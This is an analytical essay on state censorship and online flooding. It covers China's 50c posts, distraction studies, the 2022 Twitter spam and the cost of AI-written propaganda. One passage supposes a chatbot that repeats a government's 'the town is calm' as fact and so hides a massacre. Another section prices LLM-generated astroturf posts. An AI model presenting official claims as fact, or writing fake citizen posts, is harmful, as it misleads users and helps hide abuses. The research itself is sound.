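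Ball and Hackemann also cite reports that governments in Russia, Belarus, Iran, Vietnam and Thailand have intervened in models or tried to build politically compliant ones. In an early case from April 2023, a Russian lawmaker complained that Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator from the bank Sberbank, produced negative pictures of Russia. Users then noticed that requests for a "Z Patriot" (Z is the symbol of the invasion of Ukraine) kept returning the same images of muscular men. In *An Ambivalent Alliance*, Beyer infers that the developers had fixed these results in advance, possibly under state pressure.

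The United States has put political conditions on models too. An executive order of July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying models that incorporate ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) treats the order and the Chinese rules as similar attempts to impose an ideology. The order is much narrower, because it governs federal purchases and not what companies may offer the public. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

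### Do alignment methods help censors?

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that these methods are equally useful to censors because they work regardless of whose intentions they serve. A developer can remove weapon-making instructions or reports of a massacre from the training data. Human raters can reward a model for declining to help a bomber or to discuss a protest. Hidden instructions and filters can enforce either policy once the model is in use. Research that makes safeguards harder to evade may also make political censorship harder to evade. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to plan for this misuse, not to stop alignment research.

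The same methods can make a censored model more truthful. When Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics, the models answered more truthfully about censored subjects. But none of the methods they tried removed all the falsehoods. Other researchers look inside models for the source of the censorship. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government.

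It is less clear whether censorship survives when a developer trains a new model on a censored model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that censorship did not carry over to a model the company CTGT trained on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and the result may depend on what the new model had already learned.

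The reply to Ball and Hackemann is right about the technology, but retraining helps some people more than others. A researcher with an open-weight model can retrain it, but someone in Zhengzhou using a company's chatbot on a phone can't, and the government can penalise the company if it retrains the model for them. Honesty training also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

### A massacre that nobody has reported

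Suppose soldiers killed protesters in a remote town last week, after the government cut off the internet. No reliable report has reached the outside world. A user abroad asks a chatbot that can search the web whether there was a massacre, and the chatbot finds only a government statement that the town is calm.

If the chatbot replies, "There was no massacre; the town is calm," it presents the government's claim as fact. This helps hide the killings even though nobody trained the model to lie. It could instead reply that it has found no independent reports, that the government says the town is calm, and that the internet there has been down since before the protest. This answer doesn't hide the massacre, but it doesn't reveal it either, because the government had already hidden it by preventing witnesses from reporting it.

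Whether a chatbot hides a crisis depends on whether the user can see that information is missing. A chatbot that warned of possible massacres in every town without news would be useless, and one that repeated every rumour would sometimes report atrocities that never happened. But a communications shutdown is a specific reason not to treat a lack of reports as evidence that a town is safe.

Now suppose that a human rights group publishes the names of the dead three months later, and the chatbot's developer blocks the group's website from the chatbot's search results. The chatbot could give the same careful answer as before and still have no information to withhold. But the developer would now be hiding the massacre, and the user couldn't tell from the answer.

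## How China's fabricated posts were measured

A government that can't delete every post about a crisis can still surround those posts with others. People in China had long suspected their government of doing this with 50c posts, social media comments written at its direction and passed off as ordinary citizens' opinions. The name comes from a rumour that the writers earned half a yuan, about 8 US cents, per post. Since nobody outside the government could tell which posts were 50c, scholars had to guess. In *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace*, Han (2015) relied on leaked directives and local news reports, and partly on whether a post sounded like official propaganda.

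In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in the southeastern province of Jiangxi. Officials had written to the office to claim credit for their 50c posts, usually enclosing the text. Journalists found a few good examples, but nobody had systematically analysed the archive's jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets and attachments. King and colleagues extracted 2,341 emails from it, and 1,208 of these contained 50c posts, which gave them 43,757 posts they knew to be fabricated.

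### Who wrote them

More than 200 government agencies supplied 99.3 percent of the posts. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth, and the rest came from bodies including the commerce bureau, the sports bureau, the district court and village offices. The researchers looked hard for signs of automated accounts and concluded that a particular person had written each post.

They found no evidence that anyone earned 50 cents, or anything extra, for posting. They guess that the work was part of an official's job or counted in performance reviews. Commenters elsewhere seem to have been paid. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*, a joint investigation with The New York Times, cites a document on software for managing commenters in Guangzhou. The document lists payments of $25 for an original post of more than 400 characters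 and one cent for a repost. *A Leaked Glimpse of "Public Sentiment Guidance" Plans* (Henochowitz, 2016) mentions a leaked spreadsheet of commenters' "payouts and bonuses".

### What the posts were about

King and colleagues sorted posts into five categories, leaving out irrelevant material such as advertisements:

- Cheerleading is general encouragement or patriotism, such as "I love China" or thanks to revolutionary martyrs.
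- Praise without argument commends a particular policy or official, or makes a mild suggestion, without answering a critic.
- Factual reporting announces government events and programmes.
- Argument takes a side on a disputed matter.
- Taunting belittles foreign countries, or people in China who favour Western ideas.

Chinese social media users often accuse one another of being 50c. The researchers sampled 128 posts by people who had faced this accusation, and 65 percent of the posts were arguments or taunts. They then read 200 posts chosen at random from the leak and found no arguments or taunts. If even 5 percent of the leaked posts had been arguments or taunts, the chance of drawing none in 200 would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. A longer search found a handful of such posts.

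The researchers estimated each category's share of the whole archive with a statistical method that does not label individual posts. Labelling can be right about most posts and still get the shares wrong. For instance, a program that called every leaked post cheerleading would label about 80 percent of them correctly but put the share of cheerleading at 100 percent.

Officials may have reported only some of their posts to the propaganda office, so the researchers downloaded everything they could find from 498 accounts that appeared in the emails. All were on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Some of these accounts belonged to real officials, who mixed 50c posts with funny videos and news of their children. The others, which King and colleagues call exclusive accounts, were pseudonymous and contained almost nothing but 50c posts and advertisements.

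Exclusive accounts were easy to find without the emails. The researchers looked for accounts with ten or fewer followers that had commented on or forwarded a post from the district government's Weibo page. They found 829 more in Zhanggong this way, then repeated the search in 100 counties chosen at random from 1,338 with a similar set-up.

| Collection | Cheerleading | Praise without argument | Factual reporting | Argument or taunting |
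|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by people accused of being 50c | 5% | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| Leaked 50c posts | 80% | 14% | Very little | Almost none |
| All posts from the leaked Weibo accounts | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| Other exclusive accounts in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| Exclusive accounts in 100 other counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 8% |

Cheerleading is the largest category in every collection except the one of posts by the accused. Its share falls from 80 to 51 percent when the collection includes posts that officials hadn't reported. Officials may have reported their most cheerful work, or some of the additional posts may have been their own opinions. The second explanation fits the finding that argument and taunting made up 11 percent of posts on the real officials' accounts and 5 percent on the exclusive ones.

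The finding also depends on what counts as argument. One leaked post thanked the government for moving villagers out of mud-brick houses. It counted as praise without argument because it wasn't a reply to anyone, but a reader angry about housing might well take it as a defence of the government's record.

### Were the other accounts really 50c?

Ordinary citizens with few followers can also comment on government pages, so the researchers checked whether they had mistaken such people for 50c authors. They privately messaged a sample of the suspected 50c accounts across China. Posing as ordinary citizens, they called the user's comment inspiring and asked about any experience of "public opinion guidance management, or online commenting", the officials' term for the work. They put the same question to known 50c authors from the leak and to a random sample of other Weibo users.

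Of those who replied, 59 percent of the suspected authors said yes, as did 57 percent of the known authors and 19 percent of the other users. If only half of the suspected authors had really written fabricated posts, about 38 percent of them should have said yes, so the result suggests that nearly all of them had.

Only 6.5 percent of people replied, though King and colleagues found few differences between those who did and those who didn't. The comparison group is a more serious problem because it included only people who had more than ten followers and did not interact with government accounts. Of these, 19 percent said yes. Enthusiastic citizens who do comment on government pages might have said yes more often, but the survey did not sample them separately.

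King and colleagues also treat a state newspaper's reaction as confirmation. In May 2016 a reporter obtained an early draft of the study, and thousands of news outlets covered it within days. *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded with an editorial in Chinese. Its editors summarised the findings, defended "public opinion guidance" as legitimate and accused the researchers of confusing official statements, state media and ordinary posts. King and colleagues point out that the editors never denied the emails were genuine.

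That is weak confirmation, because the editors also wrote that they could not verify the researchers' examples and that these added up to a false picture of the Chinese internet. The German broadcaster DW concluded that the newspaper had neither acknowledged nor denied that the 50c workforce existed. The editorial is better evidence of its writers' worries. They complained that local problems could suddenly draw the whole internet's attention, and claimed that Chinese society broadly accepts the need for guidance. Among comments that expressed an opinion, 82 percent on the newspaper's own site agreed, but only 30 percent on Weibo did.

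### From one district to 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. (The early draft put it at 488 million, the figure in news stories such as MPR News' *Study* (2016).) They reached this number in four steps:

1. The leak contained 30,215 posts from a single year. It also contained 202 of the 1,031 exclusive accounts that the researchers had found in Zhanggong. If it captured the same fraction of posts as of accounts, the district's total was 30,215 × 1,031/202 = 154,216.
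2. About 62 percent of Zhanggong's 468,461 residents used the internet, assuming that they matched the rate for urban residents in a national report. This gives 154,216/290,446 = 0.531 posts per internet user.
3. Jiangxi had 22.1 million urban residents, 62 percent of them online, and 23.1 million rural residents, 27.5 percent of them online. At 0.531 posts per user, the province produced 10.65 million posts.
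4. Dividing 10.65 million by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gives 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying that by China's 617.58 million internet users gives 448 million.

The last two steps use different numbers of internet users for the same province. The populations and percentages in step 3 imply about 20.1 million users, but step 4 divides by 14.68 million. The smaller user count alone raises the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying 617.58 million by 0.531 instead gives about 328 million posts.

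The higher figure could still be right. If the smaller count of users is accurate for Jiangxi, the percentages in step 3 are too high for the province and may also be too high for Zhanggong. For the rate to be 0.7255, Zhanggong would need to have had about 213,000 internet users, or 45 percent of its residents. But that argument doesn't appear in the study, and 45 percent would be low for an urban district when the figure in the national report was 62 percent.

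The study's best-known comparison, that about 1 in every 178 posts on commercial social media was fabricated, contains a simpler mistake. The figure comes from dividing about 80 billion commercial posts by all 448 million fabricated ones, but the study estimates that 52.7 percent of the fabricated posts were on government websites. That leaves 212 million on commercial sites, or about 1 in 380 posts. If the national total of fabricated posts was 328 million, the share is about 1 in 520.

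The assumption that Zhanggong was typical matters more than either correction. More than 18,000 of the 30,215 posts, or about 60 percent, came from one burst around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when Chinese families tend their relatives' graves. Most of these posts praised revolutionary martyrs. Zhanggong was once part of the Jiangxi Soviet, a territory that Mao Zedong and other Communists set up in 1931, so its officials may have had more reason than most to write about martyrs. If the average county had no such burst, the national estimate would fall by more than half.

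Step 1 is also fragile, because exclusive accounts carried only 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts (1.6 percent), yet including such accounts from outside the leak multiplies the district's total by five. King and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error, so they published their assumptions for others to change. A total in the hundreds of millions is plausible, but the specific figure of 448 million is unreliable.

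An average over all social media can also hide places where fabricated comments are common. *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata* (Miller, 2016) analysed 70 million comments on 19 Chinese news websites and estimated that government commenters had written about 15 percent of them. Miller identified these commenters from data about their accounts and working patterns, without labelling comments by hand. The method recognised posts from a leaked collection with up to 94.1 percent accuracy, but this test on known government posts doesn't show how often it misclassifies ordinary readers as government commenters.

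### Were officials trying to distract people?

The leaked posts came in bursts. The eight largest contained about 35,000 posts, or 80 percent of the total. Two of these bursts closely followed violence in Xinjiang, on the other side of the country from Zhanggong.

After riots in Shanshan in the summer of 2013, the district's propaganda office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and called the events a terrorist incident. By 8 p.m. it was telling the city it had created hundreds of posts, and the total eventually reached about 1,100. They covered subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival. In May 2014, about 3,500 posts on good governance, people's livelihoods and other harmless topics immediately followed a railway explosion in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital.

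In both cases, officials changed the subject within hours or days of an event that might have led to protests. This is good evidence for distraction, but the two bursts together contain only about a tenth of the leaked posts. Most of the other large bursts coincided with scheduled events, such as political meetings, Qingming and a new holiday for martyrs. King and colleagues argue that officials also fear unrest at these times. Qingming has been a focus of protest before, and the provincial government had told local officials to be vigilant around it. However, propaganda offices have an obvious reason to write about martyrs on the martyrs' holiday even if they don't expect a protest.

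The emails contain instructions to "promote unity and stability through positive publicity" and to guide opinion during "emergency events", but they don't give a reason for each burst or show whether the orders came from Zhanggong or from higher up. Officials in Zhanggong created 156 new accounts in February 2014, the month Xi called for better online guidance, compared with an average of about eight a month. This is a sign that they responded to Beijing, but it doesn't show that Beijing planned the response to Shanshan.

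Han's work suggests a more mundane explanation for the cheerleading, and King and colleagues accept that it is possible. Officials with other jobs may repeat slogans because the propaganda system has always rewarded slogan-writing. A tax inspector who must report ten comments by the evening can fill the quota by praising a martyr, without knowing anything about Xinjiang. The posts could also be routine propaganda on holidays and deliberate distraction after a riot.

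King and colleagues did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone, which would require evidence about readers. But we can use their counts to estimate roughly how much the posts could have buried. Scaled as in step 1, the 1,100 leaked posts after Shanshan would represent about 5,600 in the whole district. If all 2,862 county-level divisions in China had done as much, which nobody has shown, they would have written about 16 million posts, roughly 7.6 million of them on commercial sites. Commercial social media carried about 220 million posts a day at the time, so those 7.6 million would have been about 3 percent of one day's posts.

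Flooding on that scale could not have hidden the riots from a determined reader. It could have worked better in the comments under a particular news story, where a few dozen posts are enough to push a witness's account off the screen. Generative AI that writes posts more cheaply can increase their number, but that alone does not put them where people will look.

### Li Wenliang and the later commenters

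A second leak shows in more detail how 50c commenters worked during a cover-up. Li Wenliang was a doctor in Wuhan whom police had threatened for warning about a new virus. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020, and grief and anger spread across Chinese social media. ProPublica and the Times obtained thousands of documents from the internet regulator's offices in Hangzhou, including orders on how to handle his death. The orders barred websites from sending alerts about it and required platforms to remove his name gradually from lists of trending topics. Commenters had to hide their identities, avoid "crude patriotism and sarcastic praise" and be "sleek and silent".

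The journalists describe the commenters' task as flooding social media with distracting chatter, which supports King and colleagues' interpretation. Their account also shows distraction being used alongside censorship and friction, on a day when officials could not simply delete the news. The warning against crude patriotism suggests that someone had noticed the older style could be unconvincing.

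Other work in Hangzhou aimed to reassure people about the virus rather than distract them from it. Officials in one district boasted that their comments about the epidemic had received more than 40,000 views, "effectively eliminating city residents' panic". The number of views doesn't measure panic, so the boast mainly shows how local officials report success to their superiors.

Since the Zhanggong leak, the government has also recruited many more people. According to *A Different Kind of Army*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, China had about 2 million paid commentators and more than 20 million part-time volunteers by 2021. Many of the volunteers were students in the Communist Youth League. Teams generally asked each volunteer for between 1 and 25 comments a month. If all 20 million had met their quotas, they would have written between 240 million and 6 billion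 comments a year, but nobody knows how many did.

A district in Shandong province ordered its team of volunteers to argue by "actively refuting" false statements, which doesn't match the findings from Zhanggong. King and colleagues had warned that the Youth League might work differently, and their definition of 50c excludes people who defend the government on their own initiative. But orders don't reliably show what people write. The Zhanggong emails also included instructions to guide opinion in emergencies, and the officials wrote about martyrs. Testing the CSET account would require a large collection of the volunteers' own comments.

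There is also reason to question the broader theory that the government responds mainly to a discussion's content and potential to cause protests. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied which users Chinese social media companies report to the government, and found that content mattered less than commonly thought and that the companies often cared more about who was posting. If propaganda offices think the same way, a celebrity's complaint might prompt a burst of 50c posts when a larger discussion among unknown users would not.

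### Flooding under the government's own name

A government can bury unwelcome posts without disguising its own. Weibo gives a blue "V" to verified accounts of organisations, including government offices and state media. During the Shanghai lockdown of 2022, residents complained bitterly about how the authorities were treating them. *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (Luo and Wang, 2025) describes how blue V accounts flooded the platform with positive posts about the government and the lockdown. Weibo users called the tactic the "Blue V Operation".

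Open flooding is much easier to count than 50c posts because the accounts are labelled. Luo and Wang drew a random sample of 300,000 active Weibo accounts and kept the verified ones belonging to celebrities, government bodies and media organisations. Government and media accounts made up 8 percent of these but wrote 29 percent of the posts between January and early May 2022, an average of about 317 per account. These figures cover posts on all topics, including the Beijing Winter Olympics and the war in Ukraine, so they measure the accounts' capacity to flood rather than how much they wrote about Shanghai.

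Luo and Wang found that when citizens could compare the government's claims with their own experience, official accounts tended to acknowledge the problem and emphasise what the government was doing about it. The accounts had more freedom to choose the story on foreign events, which citizens found harder to verify. Posts about food deliveries elsewhere can't persuade someone locked in a Shanghai flat without enough food that she has plenty, but many such posts may leave her unsure whether her neighbours are hungry too.

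## Distraction and how its effects are measured

In August 2014, an earthquake killed or injured thousands of people in Yunnan, China. Within hours, Chinese media were full of stories about an internet celebrity who had apparently confessed to gambling and prostitution, and the Chinese Red Cross begged the public to ignore the scandal. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) describes this as a concerted government effort to distract the public from the earthquake and the state's poor preparations for it.

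A case like this has to meet three conditions to count as distraction:

- Something happened that was unwelcome to the government.
- Official output, meaning what the government and the media it controls publish, then shifted to another subject.
- The shift would not have happened without the unwelcome event.

The earthquake and the burst of scandal stories are easy to document, but showing that the stories ran because of the earthquake is much harder, since editors might have covered a celebrity's confession heavily in any week.

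Much of the official output during the Shanghai lockdown stayed on the same subject, so it was not distraction by this definition. Luo and Wang counted 1,595 statements by government and media accounts about people or supplies supporting Shanghai. One hashtag celebrated the more than 38,000 medical staff who had rushed there from 15 provinces.

Holidays make it hard to tell whether a burst of government posts is a response to a crisis, because officials might have written the posts anyway. Suppose a riot breaks out on a Monday, and by Thursday, which is Martyrs' Day, officials in a distant district have written 1,000 posts about revolutionary martyrs. If they also wrote 1,000 for the holiday last year, when there was no riot, this year's posts may have nothing to do with the riot. If they wrote 1,400 this year, the extra 400 might be a response to the riot, or Beijing might have ordered a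 bigger celebration. Comparing the district with its neighbours would not settle the matter, because their officials may have been trying to distract people too. The 50c posts that followed the Shanshan riots are therefore better evidence of distraction than the far larger burst at the Qingming festival.

### Changing the subject in Venezuela, Russia and Syria

Munger, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), in *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets*, studied the Venezuelan protests of 2014, when opponents of President Nicolás Maduro blockaded parts of Caracas from 12 February to 8 May. The government couldn't make American companies delete posts, and denying the inflation and crime behind the protests would have been futile because Venezuelans experienced both. Munger and colleagues expected government politicians to raise many other subjects instead, so that the protesters' complaints would look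 like one of several political discussions.

They collected 105,516 tweets that 121 members of the National Assembly sent between December 2013 and May 2014. They used software to group the words into topics, then measured how widely each side spread its tweets across those topics each day. The measure was Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a day's text that belongs to each topic. A side that tweets about a single topic scores 0, and one that divides its tweets equally among four scores 2.

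Both sides' scores fell for almost two months before the blockades. The government side's score then began to rise, while the opposition's kept falling. Early in the protests, government politicians were covering a significantly wider range of topics than before, and the opposition a significantly narrower one (p < 0.01 for both). Government politicians also promoted long, ready-made hashtags, whereas the opposition's hashtags named particular people and places. But the government side began to narrow its focus again in mid-March, and a different method of finding topics only partly supported the main result.

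Some of the change could be due to the dates, since the protests began on a national holiday and the first anniversary of the death of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, fell three weeks later. The opposition's tweets changed in the opposite direction over the same period, which weakens this explanation, though the opposition had less reason to commemorate Chávez. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of distraction because it measures how varied the topics are, not whether politicians changed the subject. Politicians would score high for answering the protesters on ten different policies and 0 for tweeting only about a celebrity scandal.

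In Russia, the unwelcome event was bad economic news. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Field, Kliger and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 100,000 articles published between 2003 and 2016 in *Izvestia*, a widely read newspaper under strong government influence. In years when Russia's GDP was lower, a larger share of the articles mentioned the United States at least twice (a correlation of −0.83, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The exception was 2008, when Russian GDP peaked but the newspaper had an American financial crisis and presidential election to cover.

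A yearly correlation over this period rests on only 14 data points, and two things can drift in opposite directions for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also compared changes from month to month. A fall in the Russian stock market predicted more coverage of the United States the following month, but changes in coverage did not predict changes in the market. The effect was small. After a 10 percent fall in the market, mentions of the United States were about 3.5 percent higher than they otherwise would have been.

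The timing doesn't prove that the newspaper was trying to distract anyone. In 2014, for instance, American sanctions hurt Russian companies and were themselves news about the United States, so an independent newspaper would also have written more about the United States after share prices fell. The content of the articles is more suggestive, because Field and colleagues found that it emphasised American moral failings and threats to the United States. That fits distraction better than persuasion, such as blaming Washington for a recession.

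Political scientists have long argued that leaders sometimes start wars to distract people from trouble at home. Publishing threatening language in a newspaper takes far fewer resources than fighting a war. *Authoritarian media and diversionary threats* (Alrababa'h and Blaydes, 2020) examines such language in major Syrian dailies from 1987 to 2018. Before the uprising of 2011, the state-controlled papers concentrated on Israel as a threat, but less so during peace negotiations. Alrababa'h and Blaydes think this was probably because the government was preparing Syrians for normal relations with Israel. After 2011, stories about foreign plots against Syria displaced coverage of Israel and other long-standing subjects.

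This is good evidence that Syrian newspapers changed which enemies they wrote about to suit the government's needs, though even an independent paper might write less about an enemy during peace talks. It is weaker evidence of distraction in the sense used here. More than two decades of hostility to Israel can't be a response to one unwelcome event. The uprising was such an event, but stories blaming it on foreign conspirators were still about the uprising.

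### The objection that this is ordinary publicity

Governments publish something every day and face bad news most weeks. Anyone who looks for a change of subject after bad news will therefore find one, and may mistake ordinary publicity for deliberate distraction.

Leaked instructions can partly answer this objection. The Zhanggong order was to guide opinion during "emergency events", which King and colleagues take to mean events that could bring crowds together. They cite a safety website that two Chinese ministries set up for young people. According to the site, a small group organises most emergency events "of a societal nature" and draws others in. But guiding opinion does not necessarily mean changing the subject.

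A better reply is to compare news that harms officials with news that doesn't. If officials are only publicising their work, they should do it equally after both. Lewandowsky and colleagues made this comparison for Donald Trump's tweets between January 2017 and January 2019. The harmful news was Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. The researchers counted daily mentions of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the *New York Times* and in headlines on ABC's evening news. They also counted how often Trump tweeted the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration", which they had chosen as his favourite subjects.

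Trump used these words more often on days with more coverage of the investigation. Every five additional ABC headlines were associated with about one additional use. The *Times*'s coverage of Brexit, which was prominent but didn't threaten Trump, had no statistically significant relationship with his use of the three words, though the imprecise estimate weakens this comparison. Still, this study gives stronger evidence than the other three that Trump would not have changed the subject without the coverage.

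Lewandowsky and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Trump planned these tweets or acted on instinct. The definition of distraction above requires only a response to the unwelcome event, planned or not. A president who talks about jobs whenever an investigation troubles him is changing the subject, even if he does it out of habit. Intent matters more for deciding how much to blame him.

### Do audiences look away?

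Officials can try to change the subject and fail to draw the public's attention. In 2026 the platform X, formerly Twitter, blamed a network of Chinese accounts for stirring up opposition to data centres in the United States. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that a researcher at Clemson University checked the accounts and found that most had received no engagement. People can read a post without reacting to it, but a network with so little engagement is unlikely to have changed what a country talks about.

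The studies of Venezuela, Russia and Syria measured what politicians and newspapers published. The Trump study also measured how news organisations responded. Each additional use of "China", "jobs" or "immigration" in Trump's tweets was associated with about 0.4 fewer mentions of Russia or Mueller in the next day's *Times*. This result is less certain than the finding about Trump's own behaviour. It was borderline significant for the *Times* and ABC separately, and clearer when the researchers averaged the two. When they estimated both relationships together and used each day's tweets to predict the next day's coverage, it was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

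The researchers also repeated the analysis with every pair of words in Trump's Twitter vocabulary, looking for pairs that he used more on days of heavy coverage of a subject and that preceded lighter coverage of it the next day. Such pairs were about 40 times as common for the Mueller investigation as for harmless subjects such as gardening and skiing. This makes coincidence less likely, but scheduled news could also explain the pattern. For example, the American government publishes employment figures on a fixed schedule. Trump might tweet about them, and editors might give them space the next morning, leaving less room for the investigation. Coverage of it would then have fallen even if Trump had not tweeted.

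News coverage is also only a rough guide to public attention. For more direct evidence, Lewandowsky and colleagues cite Google searches from late 2016, shortly before Trump took office. As news broke that he had agreed to pay $25 million to settle lawsuits over Trump University, he repeatedly attacked the cast of a Broadway play on Twitter. People searched for the Broadway dispute far more than for the settlement. But the dispute may have been more interesting to people than a legal settlement, and the searches don't show how many people would have looked up the settlement if Trump hadn't tweeted about the cast.

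A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe one in which local American newspapers ran stories on selected subjects on randomly chosen days, and public discussion of those subjects rose by more than 60 percent. This is strong evidence that publishers can draw attention to a subject, but distraction also requires people to pay less attention to something else.

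None of the four studies measured whether people changed their beliefs or stayed away from a protest. The Venezuelan protests did end, but by then the government had jailed an opposition leader, let armed groups attack protesters, and bulldozed the camps. At least 40 people had died. Any effect of the politicians' tweets would be hard to separate from the effects of these events.

Researchers could test the effects of distraction directly by adding unrelated stories to the news feeds of randomly chosen people after a disaster. They could then ask these people and a comparison group how much they knew about the disaster, whom they blamed for it and how many of their neighbours they thought were angry. The last question matters because distraction could prevent a protest just by convincing angry people that everyone else had stopped caring.

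### The spam that buried China's protests

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many people blamed COVID restrictions for blocking the victims' escape, and protests spread to several Chinese cities. People who searched Twitter for those cities' names in Chinese found many advertisements for escorts and gambling. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* describes an analysis in which suspected spam at one point made up more than 95 percent of the latest results for "Beijing".

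Several news outlets suggested that the Chinese government was responsible for the spam. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote that it initially looked like an intentional attack. By the end of the week he was less sure. According to Semafor's *Twitter’s Chinese “sex bots” may just be sex bots* (2022), he thought Twitter's ability to fight spam in languages other than English might be collapsing.

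If the government had posted the escort advertisements, that would have been flooding rather than distraction, because nobody expected people to start discussing escorts instead. But researchers still had the same difficulty finding out whether the posts would have appeared anyway.

David Thiel, a colleague of Stamos, argued in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* that much of the surge was an illusion. Suppose advertisers post 50,000 ads every day, and Twitter takes three days to delete 80 percent of them. Anyone who searches will find 50,000 ads for each of the last three days and 10,000 for each day before that. If a protest began three days ago, the ads will seem to have increased fivefold in response, even though advertisers posted the same number every day.

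Thiel tested this by repeatedly searching for the names of 39 cities. A search begun on 29 November showed a peak of about 70,000 posts on the 28th. When he searched again on 8 December, almost half of those posts were gone. Another search showed that the spam had been common since at least 15 November, nine days before the fire. On 4 December, when the protests had largely ended, he found even more of it than in November.

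The advertisements also seem to have been genuine. Semafor found the same kinds under the Chinese names for Berlin and London. When its reporter contacted an escort service, someone promptly asked where in Beijing the client was. Such businesses routinely use popular hashtags. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) reports that tweets promoting illicit goods had a median of five hashtags, compared with none for other tweets, and that illegal gambling operators used football hashtags during the 2022 World Cup. The World Cup opened four days before the fire, so gambling advertisers had a commercial reason to post more that week.

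Some of the evidence still points towards the government. NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022) identified more than 3,500 accounts that tweeted over 72 times a day and regularly mentioned China's three largest cities. Their number peaked on 28 November and returned to its earlier level in December. This is hard to reconcile with Thiel's finding that spam grew in December, although he counted posts rather than accounts. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson, told NPR he would bet that the data included some government accounts, but that they were very hard to separate from the rest. He and his colleague Patrick Warren also thought the government would more likely have targeted the places where people were protesting.

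Most of the spam was probably commercial. But Thiel accepts that it buried real posts about the protests, so a government can benefit from flooding that it did not order. This could easily happen again. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes more than 1,000 similar accounts active in May 2024. None advertised both gambling and sexual services, which suggests that many separate operators were involved.

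The accounts may not reveal who is using them. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found accounts on sale for less than 50 cents each. It also investigated accounts that had harassed the journalist Vicky Xu, probably on behalf of the Chinese state, and traced several to a commercial vendor. If governments and escort services buy from the same vendors, a new account with a random name is weak evidence that either one is running it.

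In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the Chinese government floods the site with pornography whenever there is unrest, using a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts. Bier joined the company in July 2025, according to the news site Domino Theory, so he was not there during the 2022 protests. He may be right, since X can see account data that outsiders can't. But The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* points out that X has not identified the accounts or explained how it counted them.

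## What generative AI makes cheaper for propagandists

A language model can write a comment in the voice of an ordinary citizen for a small fraction of a cent. This seems to make flooding a far more powerful way to hide a crisis than it was when officials had to type every post. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Writing was the bottleneck, meaning the main thing that limited how much governments could post.
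2. AI text passes as human.
3. The posts reach people.
4. They change what people pay attention to or believe.
5. The government's opponents gain less from the same tools.

Flooding can succeed without fooling or persuading anyone, as when escort advertisements buried posts about China's 2022 protests. But the flood has to appear where people are looking, and cheaper writing makes little difference to a government that already had enough writers.

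### The price of 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricated 448 million posts in 2013. That figure is unreliable, but it can be used to illustrate the labor involved. If each post took one to two minutes to write, the total was between 7.5 and 15 million hours, or full-time work for about 3,700 to 7,500 people at 2,000 hours a year each.

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. At 60 tokens a post, a model would have to write about 27 billion tokens. The table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens and a cost of $10,000 a year per worker.

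| Task | Further assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| People write the posts | One to two minutes each | $37 million to $75 million |
| A model writes the posts | 60 tokens each | $27,000 |
| The model first reads what it is answering | 500 more tokens per post | $224,000 |
| Buying accounts | Ten posts a day per account, new accounts every month, 50 cents each | $736,000 |
| People check the model's posts | Ten seconds each | $6.2 million |

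The account price is the highest DFRLab reported for spam accounts on sale in 2024, and accounts on other platforms may cost more. Token prices vary widely between models, but even at $25 per million tokens, the writing would cost only about $672,000. Nearly all the remaining expense is for paying people to check the posts. A government that doesn't mind embarrassing mistakes could skip the checking and spend about $1 million.

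These savings are large in proportion, but the Chinese government was never short of writers. Even 7,500 people is fewer than three for each of the country's county-level divisions. The officials in Zhanggong seem to have written their posts alongside other work and without extra pay, and China later recruited millions of volunteers. Beijing could probably have doubled the number of posts without AI. A small country, or a local office with no staff to spare, has more to gain from AI.

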